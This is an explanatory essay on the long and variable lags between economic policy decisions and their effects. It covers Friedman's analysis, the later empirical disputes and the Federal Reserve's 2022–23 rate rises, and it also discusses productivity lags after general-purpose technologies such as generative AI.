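# Long and variable lags in economic policy and in the spread of transformative technologies

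## What a lag is and how economists measure one

Economists use the phrase "long and variable lags" for the delay between a decision by a government or central bank and its effect on the economy. The American economist Milton Friedman, who made the idea famous, argued that these delays are so long and so hard to predict that a policy meant to steady the economy can take effect at the wrong time. A stimulus designed for a slump, for example, may reach shops and factories during the next boom. Economists describe a similar delay after the arrival of a major technology. Factories had electric motors, and offices had computers, long before national statistics recorded much gain in output per hour. It is not yet clear whether generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request, will follow the same pattern.

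A policy lag is the time from when the economy needs a change of policy to when people feel its effect. Friedman split it into the time taken to recognise the need, the time taken to act, and the time before the action affects output, jobs or prices. Economists often combine the first two into the "inside lag" and call the third the "outside lag". Most of the statistical work concerns the outside lag.

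### A response over time

Take one action, say a rise of one percentage point in a central bank's interest rate, and one outcome, say national output. The effect is a path rather than a single number. Jordà (2023), in *Local Projections for Applied Economics*, defines it as the gap between two forecasts that use the same information, one with the action and one without:

effect after h quarters = (expected output in h quarters, with the action) − (expected output in h quarters, without it)

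Economists call this path an impulse response, a term they took from signal processing. In 1949 A. W. Phillips built a machine that drew one. Water ran through pipes and valves that represented the sectors of an economy, and the flow moved a pen across graph paper.

The numbers below are invented.

| Quarters after the rate rise | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
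| Output lost compared with no rise (%) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Addition to the loss in that quarter (points) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The first effect comes after one quarter, and the loss peaks after seven. The average lag weights each quarter by the share of the total loss added in it: (1×0.1 + 2×0.1 + 3×0.2 + 4×0.2 + 5×0.2 + 6×0.1 + 7×0.1) ÷ 1.0 = 4 quarters. The lag could therefore be correctly reported as three months, a year or twenty-one months, depending on the measure. If economists looked at the growth of output instead of its level, they would put the peak somewhere in quarters three to five. An effect that builds up over several quarters like this is a distributed lag.

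The average lag is less clear-cut in real data. In *How Feasible Is a Flexible Monetary Policy?*, Cagan and Schwartz (1987) presented five estimates of how changes in the US money supply affect national output in current dollars, with average lags ranging from 1.2 to 6.1 quarters. Some of that spread comes from how they calculated the averages. In three of the five estimates, output overshot and then fell back, making the later effects negative, so for those three they averaged only through the third quarter after the change.

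The measured lag also depends on which policy action it is counted from. In *The Lag in the Effect of Monetary Policy* (1971), Hamburger compared studies that measured American monetary policy differently. When economists used the money supply, output responded fully within four or five quarters. When they used the reserves that banks hold without borrowing from the central bank, less than 40 per cent of the effect appeared within five quarters, and the full effect took two and a half years.

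Economists cannot observe what would have happened without a policy action, and it is harder to estimate because central banks respond to the economy. They raise rates when inflation is climbing, so a naive comparison would make the rate rise look like the cause of the inflation that prompted it. Economists usually address this by studying only surprises, the parts of decisions that markets did not expect. *About a rate of (general) interest* (Burr and Willems, 2024), which describes how the Bank of England's staff see the matter, uses the movement in market interest rates within a thirty-minute window around each decision, because other news is unlikely to explain a jump in so short a time.

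Part of a measured lag can be the policy continuing, though, because a surprise rate rise tends to keep rates higher for a while. Jordà (2025), in *Comment*, gives a small model in which three-quarters of any effect carries over into the next period. A one-off policy change of one unit has its largest effect, also one unit, immediately. If half of the policy change also carries over each period, the effect peaks at 1.25 units one period later.

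### How policy reaches spending and prices

Monetary policy is a central bank's use of interest rates, and sometimes large bond purchases, to raise or restrain total demand for goods and services. In the United States, the first rate it influences is the federal funds rate, which banks charge one another for overnight loans. The Federal Reserve's *Monetary Policy* explains that the central bank steers this rate by changing the interest it pays on banks' deposits. Rates on short-term and floating-rate loans follow quickly. Longer-term rates, such as those on many mortgages, depend on what people expect short-term rates to be in the future. Share prices, house prices and the exchange rate also move. When rates rise, households put off buying cars and houses, and firms postpone buying machines that no longer look worth the cost of borrowing. Sales weaken, firms hire less, and wages and prices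 rise more slowly.

Burr and Willems divide this chain into a fast stage and a slow one. Financial markets react to news at once, so borrowing costs and asset prices adjust quickly. Spending, jobs and prices take longer, partly because contracts hold prices and wages still. Before the pandemic only about a fifth of British prices changed in any month, and British employers typically reset wages once a year. For a surprise rise of one percentage point between 1997 and 2019, Burr and Willems report these peaks:

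| Outcome in the UK | Size at peak | Time to peak |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange rate | up 2% to 7% | about 1 quarter |
| Price level | down 0.3% | 1 year |
| Unemployment rate | up 0.5 points | about 1.5 years |
| Output | down 1.3% | about 2 years |

The effect on prices peaks before the effect on output. Weak demand alone would not easily explain this, but a stronger pound also makes imports cheaper directly, and firms that expect a slowdown may hold down their prices before it comes.

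These dates are for peaks and don't show when an effect begins. In *The Short Lags of Monetary Policy*, Buda, Carvalho and colleagues (2026) built daily measures of the Spanish economy, using bank transactions for consumption and investment and official records for output and employment. Consumption and output responded significantly within weeks, while the responses of employment and consumer prices peaked only after long lags. According to Buda's summary of the paper, grouping the same data by quarter moved the significant responses to longer lags, while grouping by week or month did not. Economists have done much of their work with quarterly statistics, so the older estimates of when an effect begins deserve less trust, though I don't suspect a simple error in their dates for the peak.

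Fiscal policy is the government's use of taxes and public spending. The San Francisco Fed's *U.S. Monetary Policy* notes that these also affect demand. A legislature usually has to pass a law, agencies have to sign contracts or send out payments, and the recipients have to spend the money. The inside lag tends to be longer for fiscal policy than for monetary policy, because a central bank's committee can change its rate at one meeting. The outside lag may be shorter, because a government that buys a bridge adds to demand directly. Because the spending often stretches over years, Jordà recommends judging a package by its cumulative multiplier, which is all the extra output up to a given date divided by all the extra spending up to that date.

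### Length and variability

A long lag and a variable lag cause different problems. If a rate cut always took exactly eighteen months to work, the central bank would need a good forecast of the economy eighteen months ahead, but it would know which month to forecast. If the delay averaged eighteen months but could fall anywhere between six and thirty, the bank would not know which month to forecast. Friedman's figures, which Hamburger quotes, show a similar range. Peaks in money growth came about 16 months before peaks in business on average, but the gap in individual cycles ranged from 6 to 29 months.

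Some variation is predictable. If most homeowners have fixed-rate mortgages, a rate rise takes longer to reach their monthly payments, and a central bank can look up how many do. When inflation has been high for a while, firms change prices more often, so policy should affect prices more and output less. Burr and Willems cite American evidence for this. Theory is ambiguous about other conditions. Firms that have just invested heavily have little investment left to bring forward, which should make rate cuts less effective after a slump, but firms short of credit should respond more strongly during one. Burr and Willems think it is too early to draw firm conclusions about whether policy is stronger in booms or in recessions.

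A lag is variable in the strict sense if, after such allowances, it still differs between episodes in a way nobody could have predicted. To look for this variation, Cagan and Schwartz applied each of their estimated lag patterns, unchanged, to American data from 1921 to 1970 and compared the predicted turning points of the economy with the real ones. The predictions typically missed by 1.2 to 2.2 quarters, hardly better than the 1.5-quarter miss from assuming that the whole effect came on a single date. Cagan and Schwartz concluded that the pattern had probably shifted over time.

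Using the wrong pattern can cause large policy errors. Cagan and Schwartz calculated the money growth needed to raise output 2 per cent above its trend within one quarter and hold it there. Under one pattern, money growth had to rise to 15.5 percentage points above its long-run annual rate, fall to 18.6 points below it in the next quarter, and then rise to 8.4 points above it, with each later move offsetting the delayed effects of earlier ones. If the true pattern were different, the same sequence would itself destabilise the economy.

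### Productivity

For technologies, the outcome of interest is usually productivity. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. It is easy to understand and fairly easy to measure, but it rises whenever workers get more equipment, whether or not anyone has found a better way of using it. The economist Chad Syverson, writing for the Economic Innovation Group in August 2026, therefore calls total factor productivity the more direct measure of what an economy can produce, since it compares output with all the inputs combined. In its simplest form it is the part of output that measured labour and capital do not account for, and economists find its growth by subtraction:

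total factor productivity growth = output growth − (capital's share × capital growth + labour's share × labour growth)

The shares are the fractions of national income that go to the owners of capital and to workers, and they add up to one. Suppose capital's share is one-third, and in one year output grows 3 per cent, capital 4 per cent and hours worked 1 per cent:

growth of combined inputs = (1/3 × 4%) + (2/3 × 1%) = 2%

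total factor productivity growth = 3% − 2% = 1%

Labour productivity in the same year grew about 2 per cent (3 minus 1). Half of that came from giving each worker more capital, and the other half is the residual. This method is called growth accounting, and its weak point is measurement. If statisticians miss some of the capital that firms build, or some of the output, the error ends up in total factor productivity.

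### General-purpose technologies and the S-shaped curve

Some useful inventions raise productivity growth only temporarily. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) contrast the light bulb with the dynamo, which turns mechanical motion into electric current. Better lighting made almost every workplace more productive, but once every workplace had it, productivity growth returned to its old rate, although the gain in output per hour remained. The dynamo led firms to rearrange their factories and develop new products and processes, and each of these changes brought its own productivity gain.

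The dynamo is their example of a general-purpose technology, which meets three criteria:

- firms across much of the economy adopt it;
- it prompts further inventions, including new products, processes and ways of organising a business;
- the core technology keeps improving, which makes new uses worthwhile.

Adoption usually follows an S-shaped curve, starting slowly, speeding up and then slowing again. At first, few firms have the technology for others to learn from, and it is often expensive and awkward to use. As more firms adopt it, experience spreads and prices tend to fall. Near the end, few firms are left to join, and most of them have little to gain. An S-shaped curve results if the share of firms adopting each year equals half the share already using the technology times the share not yet using it. Under this rule, about 1 per cent of all firms adopt in a year when 2 per cent already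 use the technology, 12.5 per cent when half do, and 2.4 per cent when 95 per cent do. Adoption takes nine years to rise from 2 per cent to about half.

Now suppose that all firms are the same size and that each becomes 5 per cent more productive on the day it adopts the technology. At 2 per cent adoption, the technology adds about 0.05 percentage points to the economy's productivity growth that year. No one would notice, because US labour productivity grew about 1.5 per cent a year through the 2010s, by Syverson's figures, and yearly growth varies by far more than 0.05 points. Nine years later the technology adds about 0.6 points, which might well be noticeable. So even a technology that raises its users' productivity at once can have a long productivity lag, the time from its first availability to a visible rise in productivity growth. The adoption lag, the time from first availability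 to use by some stated share of firms or people, depends on the share one picks.

Real firms do not gain from a technology on the day they adopt it. People try a technology before they rely on it. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, cite a Gallup survey from the end of 2025 in which half of American workers had used AI at work but only 13 per cent used it daily. A productivity gain often comes later still, because it depends on complementary investment in staff training, reorganisation, new software and sometimes new buildings. In the invented economy above, a three-year wait between adoption and gain would move the fastest productivity growth from year nine to year twelve without changing the adoption curve. Much of this investment creates intangible capital, such as a better way of organising work, which national accounts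 mostly leave out. Measured productivity can therefore dip before it rises, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve.

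## Friedman's case: money and business cycles in the United States

Friedman wrote of "long and variable lags" as early as 1948, twelve years before he published his best-known figures on them. Friedman's *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability* (1948) proposed a way to steady the American economy without anyone having to decide when to act. The government would choose its spending, tax rates and rules for unemployment pay on long-run grounds, then leave them alone through booms and slumps. In a slump, tax receipts would fall and payments to the unemployed would rise, and the government would cover the resulting deficit by creating money. In a boom, it would run a surplus and withdraw money. Banks would have to hold a dollar in reserve for every dollar of deposits, so their lending could no longer expand or shrink the money supply.

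Friedman acknowledged that the plan might not work. The delay between a deficit and its effect on consumers and producers might be so long and variable that the stimulus often arrived after the economy had recovered for other reasons. The automatic deficits would then be one more random disturbance. He argued only that officials who chose their measures case by case would usually act later than the automatic system, and so do harm more often.

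### How Friedman ranked the measures

He compared the measures on each of the three delays in a policy lag: recognising the need, acting on it and waiting for the effect.

The automatic system has no recognition delay, because a worker who loses a job pays less tax whether or not anyone has noticed a slump, whereas officials have to notice it. Accurate forecasts could make their delay negative by letting them act before the need arose, but Friedman thought the forecasters' record was too poor for that.

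Once officials see the need to act, a central bank can buy or sell bonds very quickly. A tax change takes considerably longer, even if legislators have settled the new rates in advance, because employers, taxpayers and tax officials must learn of it and new forms must go out. Changes in public spending on goods and services are likely to take the longest, because projects need time to start and stopping them abruptly is wasteful.

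Friedman suspected that the order was reversed for the lag between action and effect. A government that starts building a road employs people almost at once. A tax cut raises disposable income, which people then have to spend. A bond purchase works only through interest rates and the assets people hold, so he expected its effects to take the longest.

| Measure | Recognising the need | Acting | Waiting for the effect |
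|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic changes in taxes and benefits | None | Very short, if well designed | Medium |
| Central bank buys or sells bonds | Not negligible | Short | Longest |
| Government changes tax rates | Not negligible | Long | Medium |
| Government changes spending on goods and services | Not negligible | Longest | Shortest |

Friedman added up each row and concluded that the automatic system was faster overall than deliberate changes in money or taxes. He was less sure about spending, though he doubted that its quick effect could make up for its slow start. He called much of this "highly conjectural" and said that economists had no trustworthy evidence on how long the effects took. Economists could later test his ranking of fiscal measures on a large case, the US stimulus law of 2009.

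### How a steadying policy can add to instability

In 1948 Friedman could say that badly timed policy might do harm, but not how bad the timing had to be. He worked that out in *The effects of a full-employment policy on economic stability* (1953, reprinted in 1966). He won the 1976 Nobel prize in economics partly for "his demonstration of the complexity of stabilization policy". In *Why Did Milton Friedman Win the Nobel Prize?* (2019), Forder and Monnery suggest that the 1953 essay was his most important contribution on the subject. They add that economists have paid it rather little attention since, partly because Friedman came to favour a looser, empirical argument.

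Let X be national income as it would be without any stabilisation policy, and let Y be the amount that policy adds or takes away at each moment. People experience X + Y. Friedman measured instability by the variance, the average squared distance from the mean:

variance of (X + Y) = σx² + σy² + 2ρσxσy

Here σx and σy are the standard deviations of X and Y, the square roots of their variances, so σy measures the size of the policy's swings. The correlation ρ ranges from −1, when policy always pushes against the disturbance in exact proportion, to +1, when it always pushes the same way, and is 0 when the two are unrelated.

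Without policy the variance is σx². Policy therefore steadies income only if the other two terms add up to less than zero:

σy² + 2ρσxσy < 0, which means ρ < −σy/(2σx)

If the policy's swings are as large as the disturbance, ρ has to be below −0.5 for the policy to help, so pushing in the right direction slightly more often than in the wrong one is not enough. If the timing were random, ρ would be zero and a policy of that size would double the variance. A smaller policy can be less well timed and still help. At half the size of the disturbance, it helps whenever ρ is below −0.25.

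The best size for a given ρ follows from differentiating the variance with respect to σy and setting the result to zero:

2σy + 2ρσx = 0, so σy = −ρσx

At that size the remaining variance is σx²(1 − ρ²). For example, if ρ is −0.5, the best policy is half as large as the disturbance and removes a quarter of the variance. If ρ is zero or positive, the best policy is to do nothing.

Lags enter the formula through the correlation ρ. As an illustration, suppose that income without policy rises and falls in a smooth wave that repeats every 48 months, and that the policy's effect is an upside-down copy of that wave, arriving a fixed number of months late. The correlation is then −cos(360° × lag ÷ 48).

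| Lag in months | ρ | Variance if policy is as large as the disturbance | Best size of policy | Variance at the best size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.87 | 0.27 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| 8 | −0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 12 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 16 | +0.50 | 3.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

The variances are multiples of the variance without policy, and the policy sizes are multiples of the size of the disturbance. With a lag of 8 months, one-sixth of the cycle, a policy as large as the disturbance leaves the variance unchanged, because it does as much harm in some months as good in others.

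If the lag is equally likely to be 4 or 12 months, the average is still 8 months, but ρ is the average of −0.87 and 0, or about −0.43, and the full-size policy raises the variance by about 13 per cent. If the lag is equally likely to be 0 or 16 months, ρ is −0.25 and the variance rises by half. The average lag is the same in all three cases, so the extra instability comes entirely from variation in the lag.

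A central bank that could foresee the wave would avoid most of this harm. It could act 8 months early, so that the effects arrived at most 4 months too soon or too late. That would make ρ −0.87 and remove 73 per cent of the variance, even though the bank would not know the lag in advance. The harm in the example therefore comes from a variable lag combined with a policy that responds only to present conditions.

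Friedman doubted that anyone could forecast so well, and his case rests on this doubt as much as on long lags. In a later passage that Cagan and Schwartz quote, he wrote that people usually learn the economy's direction only months afterwards. Policymakers need to know where it will be heading when their measures take effect, which he thought might be anywhere from half a year to two years later.

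### The evidence from 18 cycles

Friedman gave his best-known figures in *A Program for Monetary Stability* (1960), drawing on his work with Anna Schwartz at the National Bureau of Economic Research, the private body that dates American booms and recessions. Besides the 16-month average lead at business peaks, the figures Hamburger quotes include an average lead of about 12 months at troughs, with a range of 4 to 22 months. Both averages cover 18 cycles.

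Friedman and Schwartz's *Money and Business Cycles* (1965) describes the method in more detail and covers slightly more cycles. They defined money as the public's cash and commercial bank deposits. This total usually grew in recessions as well as in booms, so it had too few peaks and troughs to simply compare with those of business. They counted only six major exceptions from 1867 to 1960, all during severe contractions, including a fall of 35.2 per cent between 1929 and 1933.

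They therefore used the percentage growth of money from one date to the next, which rose and fell much more regularly. The series was jagged, partly because of errors in the underlying figures, and before 1907 they had figures only once or twice a year. They dated its turning points in two ways. One was to mark the peaks and troughs of growth in each cycle. The other was to replace the jagged line with a staircase of high and low growth rates and mark the month in which each step ended. The results for 21 business peaks and 21 troughs between 1870 and 1960 were far apart:

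| How they dated the change in money growth | Average lead at business peaks | Average lead at business troughs |
|---|---|---|
| Peak or trough of the growth rate | 18 months (standard deviation 7) | 12 months (standard deviation 6) |
| End of a high or low step | 7 months (standard deviation 8) | 4 months (standard deviation 6) |

For the recession that began in 1923, the measured lead depends heavily on the choice of method. Business peaked in May of that year. Money growth had peaked thirteen months earlier, in April 1922, but the step of high growth ended only in May 1923, so the lead is thirteen months by the first method and zero by the second. For the business peak of August 1929, the two methods give closer results, with leads of 21 and 16 months.

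Both methods show a great deal of variation, which Friedman and Schwartz could not explain. They looked for a trend over time, a change after the founding of the Federal Reserve, a difference between mild and deep depressions, and a relationship between the lead and the size of the upswing or downswing before or after it. None was statistically significant. On this evidence the lag was variable in the strict sense, since a central banker could not have used any of these facts to narrow the range. But with a sample of only 21 peaks and 21 troughs, they could easily have missed a real difference.

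A lead does not prove that money caused the later change in business. Banks may lend more when trade is good, so business may affect the money supply. Friedman and Schwartz also considered whether money growth might fall during expansions and rise during contractions. The apparent long lead would then be a shorter lag, with money growth moving in the opposite direction to business. They reported that their tests decisively favoured the long lead.

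They also found that larger swings in money growth tended to go with larger swings in business. On one index of business activity, the rank correlation between the two was 0.70 for expansions and 0.78 for contractions. When they measured business by payments through banks, the correlation was only 0.27 for expansions, against 0.64 for contractions. This is some evidence that money and business are connected, but it does not help show when the effect occurs.

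### Why the lead may be too long

Friedman's figures compare the growth rate of money with the level of business activity. Economists who doubted the long lag objected that this comparison can create a lead by itself. Anything that moves in a smooth wave grows fastest halfway up, a quarter of a cycle before its peak. If money, measured against its long-run trend, rose and fell in step with business over a 48-month cycle, its growth rate would still peak 12 months before business did. On this argument, most of Friedman's 16-month lead could result from the comparison, and the true lead might be about 4 months.

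The comparison is appropriate if spending depends on how fast money is growing rather than on how much of it there is. But the step dates suggest that the objection has merit. When growth drops from above average to below average, money starts to fall relative to its trend, so the end of a high step is roughly a peak in the level of money relative to trend. At business peaks, the two methods differ by 11 months, almost exactly the gap expected from the quarter-cycle argument.

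The two sets of dates lead to quite different conclusions in the 48-month illustration if the lags have a bell-shaped distribution and policymakers react instantly to present conditions. With an average lag of 18 months and a standard deviation of 7, ρ is about +0.46, and an active policy of any size makes the economy less stable. With an average of 7 months and a standard deviation of 8, ρ is about −0.35. A full-size policy would then raise the variance by about 30 per cent, but one about a third as large as the disturbance would lower it by 12 per cent. The calculation overstates how well policy would work by leaving out the inside lag, and probably understates it by treating all the variation in lags as real, since some of it must come from errors in dating.

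Cagan and Schwartz later listed the dates of steps in money growth from 1921 to 1970, using a narrower definition of money. The median lead over turning points in business was two quarters, and the middle half of the leads lay between one and a half and four quarters. Some leads were far from the median. After money growth stepped down in the third quarter of 1955, business did not turn down until eight quarters later. Four steps, two in 1962 and two in 1966, had no matching turn in business, and no recession followed the drop in money growth in early 1966.

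### The dispute over the length of the lag

In a 1960 reply to Friedman, the economist J. M. Culbertson asked why the fluctuations of the previous decade had been so mild if government policies acted with such a long and variable lag. In a passage that Hamburger quotes, he argued that the main direct effects of monetary and fiscal adjustments came within three to six months, soon enough to help if governments acted fairly early.

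A mild decade is weak evidence that policy stabilizes the economy. Economists observe only the combined effect of policy and other disturbances, so they cannot tell whether policy calmed the economy or the disturbances were small. Friedman and Schwartz made a similar point about the 1920s, when many people credited the new Federal Reserve with the stability that preceded the Great Depression.

John Kareken and Robert Solow objected in 1963 that Friedman had neglected how the effect of monetary policy is spread over time. They thought policy worked faster than he believed, though more slowly and less reliably than the Federal Reserve seemed to assume. The full effect on spending might take a long time, but some of it came early and built up, so policy had substantial power to steady the economy after six to nine months.

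Thomas Mayer answered in 1967 that their own estimates did not support their criticism. They had estimated the complete lag only for firms' investment in inventories, and it was much longer than Friedman's. They had estimated only part of the lag for business equipment, and that part alone was longer than Friedman's whole lag. Mayer said that they should have criticised Friedman for underestimating the lag.

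Mayer was right about the total effect, but Kareken and Solow's argument also depends on timing. If a central bank wants to soften a recession that will last a year, only the part of the effect that arrives within that year helps. The rest arrives afterwards, and if the bank no longer wants it by then, the bank has to take further action to cancel it.

By the end of the 1960s the two sides had largely switched positions on the length of lags. Friedman's allies, the monetarists, now reported short lags, while their opponents reported long ones. Monetarists saw the money supply as the main influence on spending. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimated an equation in which an extra $1 billion of money raised national output in current dollars by $1.6 billion in the same quarter and by $6.6 billion over four quarters. A large model from the Federal Reserve Board and the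 Massachusetts Institute of Technology implied almost no effect in the first quarter and a gain of only about $400 million after four.

In a 1971 survey, Hamburger tried to find out why. One possible reason was the type of model. The St. Louis economists related output directly to money, while the Board's model traced the effect through the separate parts of the economy. But when economists used the same measure of policy in both types of model, the results were similar after the first three or four quarters.

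Another possible explanation was seasonal adjustment. Arthur Laffer and David Ranson used unadjusted data for 1948 to 1969 and found that money had virtually all its effect in the quarter in which it changed. Hamburger re-estimated their equation from 1953 onwards and found that the largest single effect came two quarters after the change, and that seasonal adjustment made little difference. Laffer and Ranson's result depended on including 1948 to 1952, a period that covers most of the Korean War.

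Estimates of the lag depended most on how economists measured monetary policy. Lags were much shorter when they used the money supply than when they used banks' unborrowed reserves. Part of the reason may be that banks need time to turn new reserves into loans and deposits, and a lag measured from the change in deposits leaves that time out. The money supply may also rise because business is already improving, which would make its effect look faster than it is.

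Even with the measure of policy settled, the data did not determine the shape of the response. In one test of the St. Louis equation, either 29 or 46 per cent of the final effect came in the first quarter, depending on whether the pattern was forced to be smooth. Both versions fitted the data about equally well. Hamburger concluded that the estimates were not precise enough to justify large or frequent short-run changes in money growth. That is close to Friedman's practical advice, even though the monetarists' newer estimates of the lag were shorter than those he had first reported.

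Friedman's account changed too. Brunner and Meltzer (1972), in *Friedman's Monetary Theory*, noted that in his later statement of the theory he no longer described lags as long and variable and mentioned six to nine months. Inflation responds more slowly. Friedman found that monetary policy takes over a year to have its peak effect on prices, and Batini and Nelson (2001), in *The Lag from Monetary Policy Actions to Inflation*, found the same in British and American data for 1953 to 2001.

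### A fixed rule, active policy or smaller steps

In 1960 Friedman proposed that the Federal Reserve increase the money stock at a constant rate, between 3 and 5 per cent a year, whatever the state of business. This was simpler than his 1948 plan, under which the money supply would have grown faster in slumps and more slowly, or not at all, in booms. Under the fixed rule, the Federal Reserve would not need to know the length of the lag, because it would not be trying to time its actions to the business cycle.

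The variance formula alone does not justify such a rule, because a small active policy is better than none whenever ρ is below zero. To prefer the fixed rule, one has to believe either that ρ is not reliably negative or that officials will not keep their actions small enough. Friedman gave reasons for thinking so in *The Lag in Effect of Monetary Policy* (1961, reprinted in part by the American Institute for Economic Research). Officials sometimes use monetary policy for other purposes, such as holding down the yield on government bonds or stopping an outflow of gold. Inertia and politics also make them slow to reverse mistaken decisions. A mistake is therefore likely to continue for months, which he thought less likely under an automatic system.

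The central bank also often cannot tell at the time what has gone wrong. Cagan and Schwartz give the example of a rise in interest rates. If rates are rising because the public wants to hold more money, the central bank can safely supply it, which will keep both interest rates and spending steady. If rates are rising because firms want to invest more, supplying more money feeds inflation.

Franco Modigliani made the best-known defence of active policy in 1976, in his presidential address to the American Economic Association. Steady money growth produces steady spending only if people's desire to hold money is also steady. If firms become pessimistic and invest less, interest rates fall, people have less reason to move their money into bonds, and each dollar changes hands less often. The same money supply then supports less spending. If wages and prices fell quickly, the existing money would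 buy more and full employment could return without help. But wages rarely fall quickly, so workers lose their jobs instead. A central bank can prevent some of these job losses by supplying more money.

Modigliani also pointed to the years from 1971 to early 1975, when money growth was fairly steady but the United States suffered severe inflation and then a deep recession. Steady money growth therefore does not guarantee a steady economy, though Friedman never quite claimed that it did. Active policy would not necessarily have done better, since oil prices roughly quadrupled in the middle of the period and no monetary policy could have fully protected the country from the effects.

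Much of the disagreement was about how much economists knew. In 1948 Friedman had conceded that his plan would probably not be the best if economists understood the causes of fluctuations much better than he thought they did. He wanted a system that relied as little as possible on untested knowledge. Modigliani thought economists already knew enough to improve on a fixed rule, provided they did not try to correct every small movement.

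William Brainard had shown in 1967 how a policymaker might act on partial knowledge. Suppose that output is g per cent below its target. Each unit of policy raises output by a per cent on average, but the true effect varies around that average with a standard deviation of s, independently of whatever else is disturbing the economy. A policy of size P then leaves an expected squared miss of

(g − aP)² + s²P²

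plus a part that policy cannot change. The first term is the gap that remains on average. The second is the uncertainty that the policy itself adds, and it grows with the square of the policy's size. Setting the derivative with respect to P to zero gives

P = (g/a) × 1/(1 + s²/a²)

If the policymaker knew the effect exactly, s would be zero and the best policy would be g/a, enough to close the whole gap. The best policy is 80 per cent of that if s is half as large as a, and 50 per cent if s is as large as a. Brainard's model has no lags, but an uncertain lag creates the same difficulty, because a central bank that does not know whether a rate cut will work this quarter or next does not know how strong its effect will be this quarter.

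This supports caution but not a fixed rule, since doing nothing is best only if policy's average effect is zero or the uncertainty is unlimited. The advice can even reverse if the assumption of independence fails. If policy tends to be strongest when other forces are pulling output down, a larger step also insures against those forces and may be the better choice. A central bank would also need a figure for s, and four years after Brainard's paper Hamburger still found respectable estimates of monetary policy's lag as far apart as one year and two and a half years.

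## The interest-rate rises of 2022 and 2023

The Federal Reserve raised its interest rate eleven times between March 2022 and July 2023, its fastest tightening in forty years. American inflation had reached its highest level since the early 1980s after the pandemic disrupted supply, governments spent heavily and energy prices jumped. Economists had far better data than Hamburger had in 1971, but their estimates of how long the rate rises would take to work still differed by years.

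The Federal Reserve's *Open Market Operations* lists the day each rise took effect, usually the day after the announcement.

| Date | Rise (percentage points) | New range (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 17 March 2022 | 0.25 | 0.25–0.50 |
| 5 May 2022 | 0.50 | 0.75–1.00 |
| 16 June 2022 | 0.75 | 1.50–1.75 |
| 28 July 2022 | 0.75 | 2.25–2.50 |
| 22 September 2022 | 0.75 | 3.00–3.25 |
| 3 November 2022 | 0.75 | 3.75–4.00 |
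| 15 December 2022 | 0.50 | 4.25–4.50 |
| 2 February 2023 | 0.25 | 4.50–4.75 |
| 23 March 2023 | 0.25 | 4.75–5.00 |
| 4 May 2023 | 0.25 | 5.00–5.25 |
| 27 July 2023 | 0.25 | 5.25–5.50 |

The rate stayed there for almost fourteen months. Cuts began in September 2024 and had brought it down to 3.50–3.75 per cent by December 2025.

| United States | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer prices, December compared with a year earlier | +6.5% | +3.4% | +2.9% |
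| Output growth | 2.5% | 2.9% | 2.8% |
| Unemployment rate in December | 3.5% | 3.7% | 4.1% |

Inflation peaked at 9.1 per cent in June 2022, only three months after the first rate rise. Either policy worked much faster than economists expected, or inflation started to fall for other reasons. The San Francisco Fed's *How Quickly Do Prices Respond to Monetary Policy?* (2024) supports the second explanation, as it estimates that the rises probably did not start to push prices down until mid-2023.

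### How researchers trace the effect of a surprise

Many modern estimates come from a vector autoregression, a set of equations that predicts each variable from the recent values of all of them. Here is a tiny invented one, with inflation measured per quarter and both variables measured as gaps from their normal levels:

interest rate now = 0.7 × interest rate last quarter + surprise

inflation now = 0.7 × inflation last quarter − 0.1 × interest rate last quarter

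Researchers estimate numbers such as 0.7 and 0.1 from past data. They then put in a single surprise, here one percentage point, and work through the equations quarter by quarter.

| Quarters after the surprise | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rate (points) | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Quarterly inflation (points) | 0 | −0.10 | −0.14 | −0.15 | −0.14 | −0.10 | −0.07 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
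| Price level (%) | 0 | −0.10 | −0.24 | −0.39 | −0.52 | −0.75 | −0.89 | −1.04 | −1.10 |

The effect on quarterly inflation peaks after three quarters. The effect on inflation over the past year, the figure in most news reports, peaks after five. After five years, the price level is still falling relative to where it would otherwise have been, because that gap widens for as long as inflation is below normal. The same two equations therefore give a lag of nine months, fifteen months or more than five years, depending on the measure.

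The surprise in a rate change is harder to identify. In a traditional vector autoregression, it is the part that the interest-rate equation does not predict. Other things also happen after each surprise, but those should average out over many episodes, as the economist John Cochrane (2023) explains.

Researchers also have to assume which variables can react to which within the same quarter, and this assumption can determine when the estimated effect begins. Taeyoung Doh and Andrew Foerster, in a 2022 article for the Kansas City Fed, assumed that inflation and unemployment respond to policy only after a delay, so the estimated first-quarter effect is zero by construction. *Beyond Aggregate VARs* (2026) defines a surprise tightening as one that lowers output and inflation immediately. Neither method can therefore show when the first effect arrives.

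Market prices measure surprise more directly. Federal Reserve governor Christopher Waller gives an example in *Big Shocks Travel Fast* (2023). If investors expect a rise of 0.10 percentage points on average and the Federal Reserve announces 0.25, the surprise is 0.15.

Romer and Romer (2023), in *Does Monetary Policy Matter?*, identified policy changes by their motives instead. They read the Federal Reserve's minutes and transcripts from 1946 to 2016, looking for occasions when officials thought output was about normal but decided to bring inflation down, knowing that people might lose their jobs. They counted December 1988 but not the smaller moves of 1987 and early 1988, because officials were then only trying to stop inflation from rising. A policy change can count under this method even if everyone expected it.

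### The review of 67 studies

Havranek and Rusnak (2013), in *Transmission Lags of Monetary Policy*, collected 67 vector autoregression studies and recorded how long the price level took to reach its lowest point after a rate rise. The average was 29 months. Lags were 25 to 50 months in developed economies and 10 to 20 in post-transition economies (formerly communist countries such as Poland and Slovakia). Financial development was the best predictor of the lag, and prices responded more slowly in countries with larger financial sectors. Havranek and Rusnak suggest that financial institutions there have more ways to protect themselves against an unexpected change in rates.

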